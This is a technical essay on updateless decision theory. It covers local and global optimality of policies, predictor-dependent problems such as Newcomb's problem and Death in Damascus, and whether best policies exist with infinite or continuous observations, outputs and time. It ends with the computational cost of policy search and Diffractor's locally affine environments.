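Taylor proved that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal. If a policy sometimes takes action b on an observation where action a has a larger sum, shifting a little probability from b to a raises expected utility. To first order, the gain is the amount shifted times the difference between the sums, so the original policy wasn't globally optimal. As Taylor later noted, Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown this in their paper on the absent-minded driver. In Schwarz's terms, the best plan is always implementable by these standards.

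The converse is false, even with a single observation. Suppose the driver gets 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for continuing past both. If she continues with probability p each time, her average payoff is 1 − p + 2p², which is highest, at 2, when she always continues. But if her policy is always to exit, she must be at the first intersection, and continuing just once would take her to the second, where she would exit for 0. So always exiting passes the test with a payoff of 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 also passes, because both actions then have the same sum, even though its average payoff of 0.875 is the lowest for any p.

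The theorem covers predictors that work by running a copy of the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through Newcomb's problem with an agent that gives equal credence to being real and being the predictor's simulation. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box loses 1,000 dollars. Taking one box is better by 499,500 dollars on average, so an agent that counts only causal effects takes one box too.

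Whether an agent that chooses one output at a time follows the best policy can depend on the probability it assigns to being a simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the opaque box at random. Weighting by expected visits gives the agent a probability of 1/3 of being the simulation. Splitting the credence evenly between the predictor's two methods, and then between the copies, gives 1/4. If the transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, the agent takes one box under either rule. If it holds 400,000, the best policy is still to take one box, which yields an average of 750,000 dollars against 650,000 for taking both. An agent that uses 1/3 does so, but an agent that uses 1/4 takes both boxes, because it calculates that taking one has an expected gain of 250,000 dollars and an expected loss of 300,000.

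Cooper and colleagues extend the result to parts of the environment that only resemble the agent, such as a twin whose chance of cooperating is some function of the agent's own. If that function is differentiable, there is a way to assign self-locating beliefs so that CDT permits every best policy. The method doesn't apply when the function jumps, as it does for an inspector who approves only robots that would stop at least 90 per cent of the time. In some such problems, no reasonable assignment works.

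### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

The simplest way to improve a policy is to revise one situation at a time and keep any change that raises expected utility. Researchers who design controllers for teams often settle for this. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) studies cooperating agents that receive different observations. According to the paper, finding the global optimum is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, but an equilibrium in which each agent responds best to the others is easier to find.

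Revising one entry at a time never makes the policy worse, but it can't leave the 100-dollar equilibrium. Revising two entries jointly would leave it, but not if a third player must also match. Separate revisions must also happen one after another. If Alice is set to press 1 and Bob 2, and both switch at once to match each other, they swap buttons and keep swapping. A processor that holds the whole table can easily revise entries in turn, but a robot that reasons about the morning only in the morning and the evening only in the evening can't.

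Random revision can move the players from both pressing 1 to both pressing 2. Each revision picks one player, holds the other's button fixed, and chooses the player's button with probability proportional to e^(αu), where u is the resulting payoff in hundreds of dollars and α sets how strongly the choice favours high payoffs. Repeating this many times is a form of Gibbs sampling, which the textbook chapter *Stochastic Simulation* presents as a way to build a random process that settles into a chosen distribution. Here, the long-run probability of each pair of buttons is proportional to e^(αu). With α = 5, both players are on 2 more than 99 per cent of the time. Starting from 1 and 1, they take about 300 revisions on average to reach 2 and 2, and a larger α makes the wait longer.

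A robot has to simulate those revisions before it acts, because last night's shelf is already chosen. Each situation also has to use the same result. Separate simulations would usually agree on the button game, which has one best answer. In the two-copy game, they would settle on each of the two winning mappings equally often, so copies using different random numbers would choose different mappings half the time. A stored random seed prevents this if every copy uses it in the same calculation.

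UDT1.1's fixed tie-breaking rule also relies on a common calculation, and sensor noise can easily break an exact tie. In *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, Taylor (2018) describes a game in which two players each choose X or Y. The payoff is 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, and 0 if they differ. Each player sees u with a small independent error, so if both choose Y whenever their own reading is above 1, they often choose differently when u is close to 1. Taylor proves that any two policies that randomise independently fall at least half a unit short of the best payoff for some u between 0 and 2.

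A shared random number removes most of the loss. For instance, the players could use it to draw a common threshold between 1 and 1.1. If their readings are never off by more than 0.001, the threshold falls between the two readings at most 2 per cent of the time. Taylor points out that players who trust a prior over u don't need the random number, because they can fix a threshold in advance that does well on average. An updateless agent has such a prior by definition. The guarantee for every u matters more to a designer who doubts the prior, or expects an adversary to choose u without seeing the random number.

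## Does a best policy exist when the stream never ends or takes continuous values?

UDT1.1 acts on the best mapping from inputs to outputs, so a best mapping must exist. In the comments on *UDT agents as deontologists*, McAllister doubted that one always does. An agent can't assume a limit on the memory it will someday have, so it can't assume a limit on the length of its inputs, and this leaves infinitely many mappings to compare. Nesov answered that any infinite object in a decision problem comes with a finite description, and the agent only has to turn that description into a finite description of a solution. McAllister accepted this for execution histories, because Dai left open how the utility function and the mathematical intuition process them. But Dai's algorithm explicitly scores every mapping and picks the one with the highest score, and an infinite set of scores may have no maximum.

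Nesov thought it would be fine if no maximum existed. In his view, the algorithm defines what a good decision is, but not how to compute one. For example, if the task is to define as big a natural number as possible, the agent's computing resources limit how well it does. He expected that one could almost always find a finite approximation that improves with more resources. McAllister replied that the theory would be better if it specified when such an approximation exists.

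Limited resources don't always make such a problem easy. In *Utility functions without a maximum*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor points out that if more of something is always better and the stock is finite, the agent takes all it can get, which leaves a simpler problem of allocation. But the discussion also warns that the choice becomes a game of logical uncertainty about which Turing machines (idealised computer programs) halt. Suppose an agent may write a program of a thousand characters and wins whatever number it prints. The agent wants the program that prints the largest number, but it can't in general distinguish a program that runs for a very long time from one that never stops.

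McAllister also worried about the sum over execution histories. If the gripper's touch sensor behaves like a fair coin and runs forever, any particular stream of readings has probability zero, so every term in Dai's sum is zero. The standard fix is to average over the first n readings and let n grow. This works if utilities have upper and lower limits and later readings matter less and less. It can fail if utilities are unlimited. For example, if there is a prize of 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ for every n, each prize adds 1 to the total, which grows without limit.

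### Endless streams of discrete readings

The gripper has two possible readings and three commands. Suppose the scores of its policies have an upper limit, and let v be the lowest number that no score exceeds. Then some sequence of policies has scores that approach v, even if none of them reaches it.

We can build a limit policy from this sequence. We list all the histories in order. There are only three commands, so at least one appears in the first row of infinitely many policies in the sequence. We put that command in the limit policy's first row and discard the policies that have a different one. Infinitely many remain, so some command appears in the second row of infinitely many of them. We put that command in the second row, discard the policies that differ, and continue in the same way. The result is a complete policy, and for any n, infinitely many policies in the original sequence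 agree with it on the first n rows.

The limit policy scores v if expected utility is continuous in the policy, meaning that two policies have nearly the same score whenever they agree on enough of the early rows. Topologists call a space with such limits compact. The argument also works for randomised policies, whose rows hold probabilities that need only be close rather than equal. Tychonoff's theorem covers both cases, and *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, a technical post on infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning under deep uncertainty), uses it for the same purpose. If the gripper could choose any whole number as its command, every policy in the sequence could have a different number in the first row, and the construction would fail at that row.

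Randomised policies are worth including when the environment depends on the agent's policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues discuss Death in Damascus, a problem in which the agent stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be. In their version, Death predicts by sampling from the agent's policy, and surviving is worth 10. Either fixed choice earns 0, while a fair coin earns 5 on average. They show that with finitely many states and actions, a best policy exists whenever payoffs are continuous in the policy, but may not exist otherwise.

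Discounting makes expected utility continuous in environments that respond only to the agent's actual commands. Let the reward r at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let the score be

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where γ is a discount factor below 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the score between 0 and 1. All the rewards after the first n steps together contribute at most γⁿ, so if two policies give the same commands for n steps, their scores differ by no more than that. With γ = 0.99, n = 459 is the first number of steps for which γⁿ is below 0.01. A policy that does best over the first 459 steps is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible score for the endless stream, whatever it does afterwards.

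For a joint sensor that reports a thousand times a second, 459 steps take less than half a second. For a reward one hour away to count half as much as an immediate one, the discount factor must be about 0.9999998 per reading. The horizon for an error of 0.01 is then about 6.6 hours, or 24 million steps.

### Putting things off

Some problems have no best policy. Suppose a robot can press a button once. Pressing it at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing at step 10 scores 0.9 and pressing at step 100 scores 0.99, so whichever step the robot picks, a later one is better. As n grows, the policy "press at step n" agrees with "never press" on more and more rows, so the limit of these policies is "never press", which scores 0.

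An agent that looks for the best option afresh at each step always prefers to wait one more step, so it never presses. A small change to UDT1.1 avoids this. The agent goes through the policies in a fixed order and takes the first that scores within 0.01 of the upper limit. If the policies are ordered by pressing time, the agent plans to press at step 100. When it repeats the calculation at step 100, it gets the same answer and presses.

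If the robot also has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, pressing at step n is worth 0.99ⁿ(1 − 1/n). This is highest at steps 10 and 11, which tie at about 0.814. The chance of a breakdown works like a discount, so a best policy exists again.

When a predictor is involved, there can be no best policy even if the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose Omega gives the agent 1 point at the start if it predicts that the agent will ever give the point back. The agent sees a blank screen at every step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so returning the point at step n leaves it with 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It always does better by returning the point later, but if its policy is never to return it, Omega predicts this and the agent gets nothing. Discounting reduces the loss from a late return, but whether the agent receives the point at the start depends on what it would do at every future step,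 however late.

If Omega checked only the first thousand steps, the agent should repay at step 1,000. More generally, a predictor that works only by running the agent on various inputs, and that always reaches a verdict, can check only finitely many rows before doing so. Any deterministic policy with the same entries in those rows gets the same verdict. A predictor that reads source code can sometimes do more. For example, it can find an instruction to repay at step one million without running a million steps. But no predictor can answer the question correctly for every program, because that would solve the halting problem.

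Bell and colleagues give a different reason to expect continuity for randomised policies. It may be infeasible to extract exact action probabilities from source code, but one can always estimate them by sampling. The inspector from the previous section approves robots that would stop at least 90 per cent of the time, so a robot that prefers to stop as little as possible should stop exactly 90 per cent of the time. If the inspector demanded more than 90 per cent, no stopping rate would be best. Suppose instead that the inspector runs ten trials and approves the robot if it stops in at least nine. A robot with a 90 per cent stopping rate passes with probability 0.74, and one with a 95 per cent rate passes with probability 0.91. The chance of approval now varies continuously with the stopping rate, so a best rate exists.

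### Real-valued readings

Suppose a pressure sensor can report any number x between 0 and 1. A policy for a single reading is a function from this interval to commands, and its expected utility is an integral. The integral is defined only if the policy is measurable, which means that the set of readings that produce each command has a well-defined probability. Sets without a well-defined probability provably exist, but ordinary controllers don't use them, and a designer loses nothing by excluding policies that do.

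Excluding unmeasurable behaviour is harder when several agents respond to each other. Kamada and Rao (2023), in *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games*, point out that one player's strategy can determine whether another's behaviour is measurable. They call a strategy quantitative if it gives measurable behaviour whatever the opponents do, and calculable if it does so whenever the opponents use quantitative strategies. If every player uses a calculable strategy, everyone's behaviour is measurable. Kamada and Rao also consider allowing unmeasurable behaviour and giving it a low payoff, but the choice of payoff is arbitrary and changes which strategies are equilibria. UDT would need a similar restriction on predictors that react to the agent's policy.

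UDT1 has a more basic difficulty with real-valued readings. If the sensor's readings are spread evenly over the interval, each exact reading has probability zero. In a world without predictors, changing the output for one exact reading doesn't change expected utility, so under UDT1 all outputs tie whatever the reading. UDT1.1 has a milder version of the problem. It compares whole policies, but changing a best policy's output at a single reading leaves the policy equally good, so the chosen policy might drop the parcel at a reading of exactly 0.5. Designers can avoid both problems by restricting the policy to a few thresholds or by giving nearby readings the same command.

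A predictor can make such an entry matter. If Omega pays 10 points to agents that would lift the parcel at a reading of exactly 0.5, the entry for 0.5 affects the payoff even though the sensor will almost certainly never produce that reading. A designer who ignores entries for probability-zero readings would lose the 10 points.

Quantisation, which rounds readings to finitely many levels, gives each level a positive probability in this example and makes the table finite for any fixed horizon. Any policy for rounded readings can also be used with exact ones, so rounding can't improve the best achievable score. The loss from rounding depends on how quickly payoffs vary with the reading. Suppose lifting a parcel at reading x is worth x − 0.35 and leaving it is worth 0. With exact readings, the robot lifts whenever x is above 0.35 and averages 0.21125. With ten equal levels, it can't distinguish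 readings just below 0.35 from those just above, and it loses 0.00125, or 0.6 per cent. For levels of width h, the loss is at most h²/8, so a hundred levels lose at most 0.0000125.

In this example the robot picks the better command at each reading, so a best policy exists without rounding. In a policy-dependent environment, there may be no best policy when readings are real-valued, even with only two commands. Suppose the robot can go left or right, and an observer who knows its policy tries to guess which. The observer sees only the first m binary digits of the robot's reading, where m is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The robot earns 1 if the guess is wrong.

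If the robot decides by the kth digit, an observer who sees fewer than k digits is wrong half the time, and one who sees k or more is always right. The robot's average is ½(1 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹), which is 0.25 for the second digit and 0.47 for the fifth. Later digits are always better, but no deterministic policy reaches 0.5, because enough digits reveal most of what any measurable policy does. A robot that ignores its sensor and tosses a fair coin gets exactly 0.5, so a best policy exists if the robot can randomize. Control theorists use a similar idea, called relaxed control, when the best plan would have to switch infinitely fast between two commands. If the sensor has only 12 binary digits, there is also a best deterministic policy, because the robot can use the last digit.

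### Real-valued outputs

An agent outputs a number *a* from 0 to 1 inclusive and earns *a* points. It gets 100 more if a perfect predictor expects it to choose a number below 1. Choosing 0.9 earns 100.9, and choosing 0.999 earns 100.999. The payoff approaches 101 as *a* approaches 1, but choosing 1 earns only 1, so no choice is best. Because the set of outputs is compact, a best choice would exist if the payoff did not drop suddenly at 1.

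Whether a jump removes the maximum depends on which side includes the edge. If the bonus went to every agent that chose 0.9 or less, the best output would be 0.9. Prediction error can also restore the maximum. Suppose the predictor's estimate is off by up to 0.01 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The best output is then 0.99, the highest at which the agent is still sure of the bonus. Above 0.99, each extra 0.001 adds a thousandth of a point but lowers the chance of the bonus by 5 percentage points, and so lowers the expected bonus by 5 points.

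With the perfect predictor, a grid of possible outputs comes close. The best choice is 0.99 on a grid with steps of 0.01, and 0.999 with steps of 0.001. But the agent has to choose from the grid rather than round afterwards. If it picks 0.997 and its hardware rounds this to the nearest hundredth, it outputs 1 and loses the bonus.

When the payoff is continuous, one can often calculate how fine the grid needs to be. Some grid point lies within half a step of the best output, so if the payoff never changes by more than L points per unit of output, a grid with spacing h loses at most Lh/2 points. This guarantee fails when the payoff jumps. Suppose the predictor gives the 100 points only if the square of the output is exactly one half. The best output is then 1/√2, or about 0.7071, which earns about 100.7 points in total. Because 1/√2 is irrational, no grid in steps of 0.1, 0.01 or any smaller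 power of ten contains it. The best choice on every such grid is 1, which earns 1 point.

### When time itself is continuous

So far, each command has had its own step. In discrete time, as *Agents and Environments* notes, every moment except perhaps the last has a next one. Continuous time has no next moment, because between any two times there is another. Suppose a gripper has to close just after a signal that comes at 2 seconds. It can't close at exactly 2 seconds, because that isn't after the signal. But however soon afterwards it closes, it could have closed sooner, so the instruction doesn't determine when the gripper closes.

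Nobody seems to have published a continuous-time version of UDT, but game theorists have studied this problem for decades. In *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, Simon and Stinchcombe (1989) treat continuous time as discrete time with an infinitely fine grid. They admit only strategies whose outcomes converge to the same limit on every sequence of increasingly fine grids, and they define the continuous-time outcome as that limit. If the signal arrives at 2 seconds and the grid has a tick every h seconds, the gripper closes at the first tick after the signal, at most h seconds late. As h shrinks, the closing time approaches 2 seconds on every sequence of grids, so in the limit the gripper closes at the same instant as the signal it responds to. This makes sense only if events at the same instant can have an order, and Kamada and Rao note that Simon and Stinchcombe allow sequential moves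 at a single moment.

Simon and Stinchcombe also compare the two kinds of game by their subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every player's strategy remains a best response from each point onwards. Near any such equilibrium in continuous time, every sufficiently fine grid has an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Conversely, if approximate equilibria on ever finer grids approach a continuous-time strategy profile and their errors shrink to zero, that profile is an exact equilibrium. These results don't carry over directly to UDT, because the best policy in counterfactual mugging includes paying on heads, which isn't the best response from that point onwards. Their definition of an outcome could still be used in UDT.

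Some rules are not consistent with any outcome. In an example from Kamada and Rao, each agent acts at time t if t has the form 1/m (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) and nobody has acted before. Suppose somebody acts at 1/5. Then nobody had acted earlier, so the rule required everyone to act at 1/6, and they didn't. The same argument rules out every other time. But if nobody ever acts, everyone breaks the rule at all of these times. No outcome fits because the rule tells agents to act at the earliest time of the form 1/m, and there is always an earlier one.

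Approximating continuous time with ever finer grids doesn't determine when agents following this rule act. If the ticks are at multiples of 1/N, the agents act at the first tick, 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows. If the ticks are at multiples of √2/N, no tick falls on a fraction of the form 1/m, so the agents never act. Because the limit depends on the grids, Simon and Stinchcombe's definition excludes the rule.

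Fast reactions between agents can also cause problems. *Stake-governed tug-of-war and the biased infinity Laplacian* (2022) studies players who bet for the right to move, and warns about strategies such as staking twice what the opponent has just staked. If two players do this, starting from a stake of 1 and with no limit on their money, the stake doubles at every tick. After one second it is 1,024 with ten ticks per second and about 10³⁰ with a hundred, and it keeps growing as the ticks get shorter.

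Kamada and Rao observe that such problems can arise with a single agent, but that one could then avoid them by making the agent's action depend only on time, not on its past actions. This wouldn't be enough for an interactive robot. Even if its policy depends only on its sensor readings, those readings can depend on its past actions, as when its camera shows its own gripper.

In continuous time, a policy can fail to determine what happens, in which case it has no expected utility. Someone has to exclude such policies before UDT1.1 can look for the best one. *Trees and extensive forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2008) characterises the game trees in which every combination of deterministic strategies leads to exactly one outcome, and finds that decision problems in continuous time don't meet this condition. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) studies games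 described by paths of action over time. Its theory works without restrictions only if the set of times is essentially well-ordered, which roughly means that every collection of times has a first member. Whole seconds have this property, but the real numbers don't, because the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no smallest member.

One way to exclude the troublesome policies is a condition called inertia, which Kamada and Rao take from earlier work by Bergin and MacLeod. After any history, an agent must keep its action unchanged for some positive length of time, however short. This prevents the infinite regress but can remove the best policy. Suppose the gripper should react as quickly as possible to a movement by another robot. No delay is best, because the gripper must wait some time above zero but could always wait half as long. A fixed minimum delay, such as the one millisecond that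 hardware might impose, removes this problem.

Another approach uses a grid of decision times but lets actions vary smoothly between them. *A Note on the Definition of Strategies in Opportunity Hunting Games* (2025) describes a version in which a player commits at each grid point to a plan for the time until the next one. *Continuous-time Markov games with asymmetric information* (2018) also uses strategies with grids and notes that they can be played directly against each other. Everyone's actions up to the first grid point determine their plans for the next interval, and so on. The approach suits the sorting robot, which could send its motors a smooth curve every few milliseconds.

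Kamada and Rao instead require that an agent make only finitely many moves in any finite period and that its strategy always have a consistent continuation when the others stay still. They criticise Simon and Stinchcombe's conditions as too strict for some random environments, because those conditions limit the number of moves and prevent a strategy from distinguishing histories whose actions differ very slightly in timing. A robot that accepts parcels until exactly noon might need that distinction. Neither approach covers agents that move at every instant, as a motor under continuous control does.

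Even when outcomes converge, the limit can lose information about the policy. Suppose two copies of the gripper see the same parcel, and each independently grabs it with probability p at every tick until one of them succeeds. They collide if both grab at once. The chance that the first attempt is a collision is p/(2 − p), which is 1/3 for p = 1/2 and 1/19 for p = 1/10. As the ticks get closer together, the first grab happens almost immediately for either value of p, so a description that records only when each copy would grab puts all the probability at the starting time and no longer contains p. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) attributes a similar point to Fudenberg and Tirole, whose continuous-time limits keep strategies and outcome probabilities separate. A designer who wants few collisions has to keep p in the description or give the copies different roles.

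### Should the theory use infinite sets at all?

Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* argues that definitions of AI agents and their environments should avoid infinite sets, which add needless complexity because physicists estimate that the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits. His agents have finitely many actions and observations and a last time step, and they round values to a finite set such as the floating-point numbers. For a given limit on the size of the environment, there are then finitely many histories, policies and utility functions. One could in principle answer any question about them by checking every case, and some policy always has the highest score.

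Every real machine is digital, so a best policy does exist for any particular machine with a fixed lifetime. For example, a controller with 12-bit outputs can choose among 4,096 values between 0 and 1. In the game with the prize near 101 points, its best output is 4,094/4,095.

The existence of a best policy doesn't settle whether that policy is sensible to build. If the robot with the button has a last step T, its best policy is to press at step T. Doubling T doubles the best pressing time, and if the robot stops one step earlier than expected, it gets nothing. With a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown at each step, the best time is step 10 or 11 for any T from 11 upwards. The two cases differ because only the one with breakdowns still has a best policy when there is no last step. A designer who expects to give a system more memory or a faster clock needs to know which kind of problem it faces.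 Similarly, a digital clock gives the two doubling gamblers a definite stake after one second, but the amount depends almost entirely on how fast the clock ticks.

The agent's own calculations can also involve real numbers. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) describes agents that can compute the value of each action to any desired precision but may still be unable to find the best one, because comparing two exactly equal values digit by digit never ends. Katayama randomises the least significant digits of the prior probabilities so that the comparison ends with probability 1. This wouldn't help in Dai's two-copy game, which has only one possible world, because the two winning mappings score the same in it. An agent that computes every score to within 0.005, picks the highest and breaks ties by a fixed rule always gets a policy within 0.01 of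 the best.

Hibbard thinks inaccurate models of the environment and limits on memory and real-time speed are more serious problems than infinity. His estimate of the universe's size, 10¹²⁰ bits, supports this view, because a complete table for one 12-bit sensor over 459 steps has more than 10¹⁶⁵⁸ rows and could not be stored.

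## How large is the search for a policy, and what makes it smaller?

There are far more possible tables than rows in any one table, so comparing every policy is even harder than storing one. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 sequence of posts by the LessWrong contributor Diffractor, works towards a version of UDT that a computer could run. Diffractor starts with a setting simple enough that we can count the policies.

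The agent has a finite set O of observations and a finite set A of actions, and a run lasts n steps. A policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history with fewer than n observations, including the empty one. The environment e takes the current history and the whole policy, and returns a probability for each next observation. A utility function gives every complete history of n observations a score between 0 and 1. UDT1.1 chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in e.

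### Counting the policies

Suppose there are two observations, two actions and ten steps. There is one empty history, two histories of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 512 of length nine, so a policy's table has 1,023 rows. Each row can hold either action, which gives 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. An eleventh step raises the number of rows to 2,047 and the number of policies to twice the square of the ten-step number. In general, the number of policies is roughly |A| to the power |O|ⁿ, which is double exponential in the number of steps, n. Plain UDT1.1 also has to compute the expected utility of every policy.

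Camera input makes the search much larger. One second of uncompressed video, at 640 by 480 pixels, 8 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, contains 73,728,000 bits, so the number of possible one-second clips has more than 22 million digits. A policy that can react to any difference between clips needs a row for each clip, and the number of policies is |A| to the power of the number of rows.

Working backwards avoids most of the search if the environment responds only to what the agent actually does, but the method doesn't work in a policy-dependent environment. It takes one comparison for each combination of past observations and actions, which is 349,525 comparisons in the ten-step example. A laptop can handle that many, though the number still grows exponentially with n.

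No other shortcut works for every environment. For each of the 2¹⁰²³ policies, there is an environment whose first observation is 1 if the agent has exactly that policy, and 0 otherwise. If only the 1 has value, every other policy scores 0, even one that differs in a single row the agent would never have reached. A score of 0 therefore doesn't indicate which row to change. If each policy is equally likely to be the winning one, a computer that tested 10¹⁸ policies a second for ten billion years would have a chance below 10⁻²⁷² of finding it.

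An agent can read the winning policy out of a description of the environment only if someone has already put the 1,023 entries into that description.

A complete description doesn't make the search easy in general, either. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which a single player forgets things. One example is an agent that someone simulates before it acts in the real world, since the real agent can't remember what the simulated one saw. An algorithm can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the game tree if the player forgets nothing, but the problem is NP-hard if the player forgets, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P equals NP. It stays NP-hard even when the tree is only four moves deep, the player has two actions in each situation, and no situation can come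 up twice in one run. This is a worst-case result, and particular games can be much easier.

### Restricting the environments

Diffractor argues from learning theory that UDT needs a smaller class of environments. Suppose an agent has to learn which strings of 20 bits have some property. If it knows that a string has the property exactly when one particular bit is 1, but not which bit, there are only 20 candidates, and it can find the right one by asking about five well-chosen strings. If the property could be any function of the string, the agent can learn the answer for a million strings and still know nothing about the other 48,576. The class of environments in which predictions about the agent can matter in any way is even larger than the class of functions on these strings.

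Learning theorists usually look for an algorithm that eventually does well in every environment in some set. In UDT, the goal is a high average score under a prior. Diffractor thinks the difference is smaller than it looks, because a prior under which an agent learns quickly must put most of its weight on a learnable set of environments. Diffractor claims this only "in a vague sense" and doesn't prove it. If this is right, no prior over all policy-dependent environments is well-behaved, and any prior that seems to work will favour some narrower class.

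On this view, UDT1.1 only appears to do without learning. Choosing a good policy requires knowing who is trying to predict the agent, how well they do it, and which commitments would be beneficial. The prior contains all of this before the first observation, and the theory doesn't explain how it got there. A real agent would have to learn much of it by experiment, which could be called updating. Diffractor accepts that the agent has to learn which world it is in, but wants it to use what it learns to make plans that account for the effects of being predictable.

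### Locally affine environments

A function is affine if it is linear apart from a constant. Diffractor calls an environment strong locally affine if, for every history h, the probabilities of the next observation are an affine function of the whole policy. With two actions and two observations, let π(h′) be the probability that the agent takes action 1 after the history h′. The probability that the next observation after h is 1 then has the form

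c + Σ w(h′) · π(h′),

where the sum runs over all the rows h′, and c and the weights w(h′) depend on h. The weight w(h′) is the signed influence of row h′ on what follows h. Its size without the sign is the influence measure. If it is 0.03, switching the action in that row changes the probability of the next observation by 3 percentage points, whatever the rest of the policy looks like.

For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a supplier sends the sorting robot one parcel, which is fragile or ordinary. The robot can handle it slowly or fast. The supplier has studied the robot's software, and likes robots that take care with fragile parcels but don't waste time on ordinary ones. Let x be the probability that the robot would handle a fragile parcel slowly, and y the same probability for an ordinary one. The supplier sends a fragile parcel with probability

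0.2 + 0.6x − 0.1y.

The fragile row has an influence of 0.6 on the first observation, so raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a fragile parcel 6 percentage points more likely at any value of y. The ordinary row has an influence of −0.1.

The influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. If we start with the policy that makes the observation least likely and switch every row to the action that makes it most likely, the observation's probability rises by the sum of the influences, and a probability can't rise by more than 1. In the example, the sum is 0.7.

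The environment that rewards a single policy breaks this limit. The chance of the good observation there is the product of the probabilities of 1,023 correct actions, and a product isn't affine. Its tangent at the winning policy still approximates it nearby, as a straight line approximates a curve near one point. The tangent gives each row an influence of 1, for a total of 1,023, and if two rows change, it puts the chance of the good observation at −1. Diffractor therefore also defines a weaker class, locally affine environments (without "strong"), which may return numbers below 0 or above 1 as long as they add up to 1. Any environment that varies smoothly with the policy has such an approximation near a given policy, but it can be useless further away.

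Influence measures also give a rough way to tell when an agent should act for the sake of a prediction. Diffractor compares the probability of reaching a history with that history's influence on the first observation. The action's ordinary consequences will usually matter more than its effect on the start of the run if the probability is much larger, and less if the influence is much larger.

In the robot example, suppose a fragile parcel earns 5 points if the robot is fast and 4 if it is slow, while an ordinary parcel earns 1 if it is fast and 0.5 if it is slow. A robot that is always fast receives a fragile parcel with probability 0.2, less than the influence of 0.6, so by this rule it should think about the supplier. This is correct, because always being fast earns 1.8 points on average, while being slow only with fragile parcels earns 3.4. But a robot that is slow with fragile parcels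 receives one with probability 0.8, more than 0.6, so it does not meet the rule's condition, even though the effect on the supplier still outweighs the lost point. The rule fails here because it compares influence with probability and leaves out how much is at stake on each side.

Some histories have more influence on the first observation than probability of occurring. Their probabilities add up to less than their influences, which add up to at most 1, so on average the agent meets at most one such history in a run, however long the run is. An agent in this class of environments would therefore rarely have to sacrifice something for the sake of its first observation, though every later observation has its own set of influences.

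### Climbing instead of searching

When the probabilities of observations are affine, expected utility usually isn't. Diffractor shows this with a game in which the agent takes a safe reward of 0.5 or fights a monster. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The agent wins if the monster is unprepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights. The chance of each observation is affine in p, but expected utility is

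0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

because p affects both whether there is a fight and how it goes. The best policy is to fight a quarter of the time, for 0.5625. Over more steps these products get longer. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues work with the same kind of polynomial, and show that one can turn any polynomial in the action probabilities into the expected utility of some game with a forgetful player.

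Diffractor has the agent make small improvements to its current policy instead of searching for the highest point of such a function. The agent begins with a guess about its own policy. At its current history, it estimates how much expected utility would change if it took each action slightly more often, counting both the ordinary effects and the effects on predictions. It then shifts its policy slightly towards the action with the largest gain and repeats the calculation.

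A cruder rule works out the gains once and takes the best action. In the monster game, more fighting helps if p is below a quarter and hurts if it is above. So an agent using this rule fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time, and plays safe if it expects to fight more often. If it estimates p by how often it has fought so far, it fights in rounds 1, 6, 10 and every fourth round after that, which is a quarter of the rounds in the long run.

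A monster that notices the pattern would be ready every time, and the agent would average 0.375, less than if it had always played safe. Diffractor would replace the simple count with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It improves these probabilities as it computes longer by letting many small programs bet against its mistakes. If the inductor's predictions of the agent missed a simple pattern, one of these programs would profit from it until the predictions changed. A monster with much more computing power might still find patterns that the programs miss.

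The climb can stop at a policy that isn't the best one. In the button game, Alice and Bob get 100 dollars each if both press 1 and 200 each if both press 2. If Bob presses 2 with probability b, Alice's gain from pressing 2 more often is proportional to 300b − 100. This is negative when b is below one third, so if both start by pressing 2 with probability 0.3, both move towards button 1 and stay there. In Dai's two-copy game, the copies win only if their outputs differ. When each returns A half the time, the gain from returning A more or less often is exactly zero, so neither has any reason to change. The climbing agent is closer to UDT1 than to UDT1.1, since it adjusts its choice in each situation as if its choices in the others were fixed.

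Diffractor expects the climb to do well in practice because a policy has so many entries, and gradient methods seldom get badly stuck when there are many directions to move in. Neural networks are the usual evidence for this, but nobody has shown that it carries over to policies that predictors react to. In related work on forgetful players, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a policy passes what is essentially Taylor's test for local optimality exactly when no small change to it brings a first-order improvement. Finding such a policy to high precision is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

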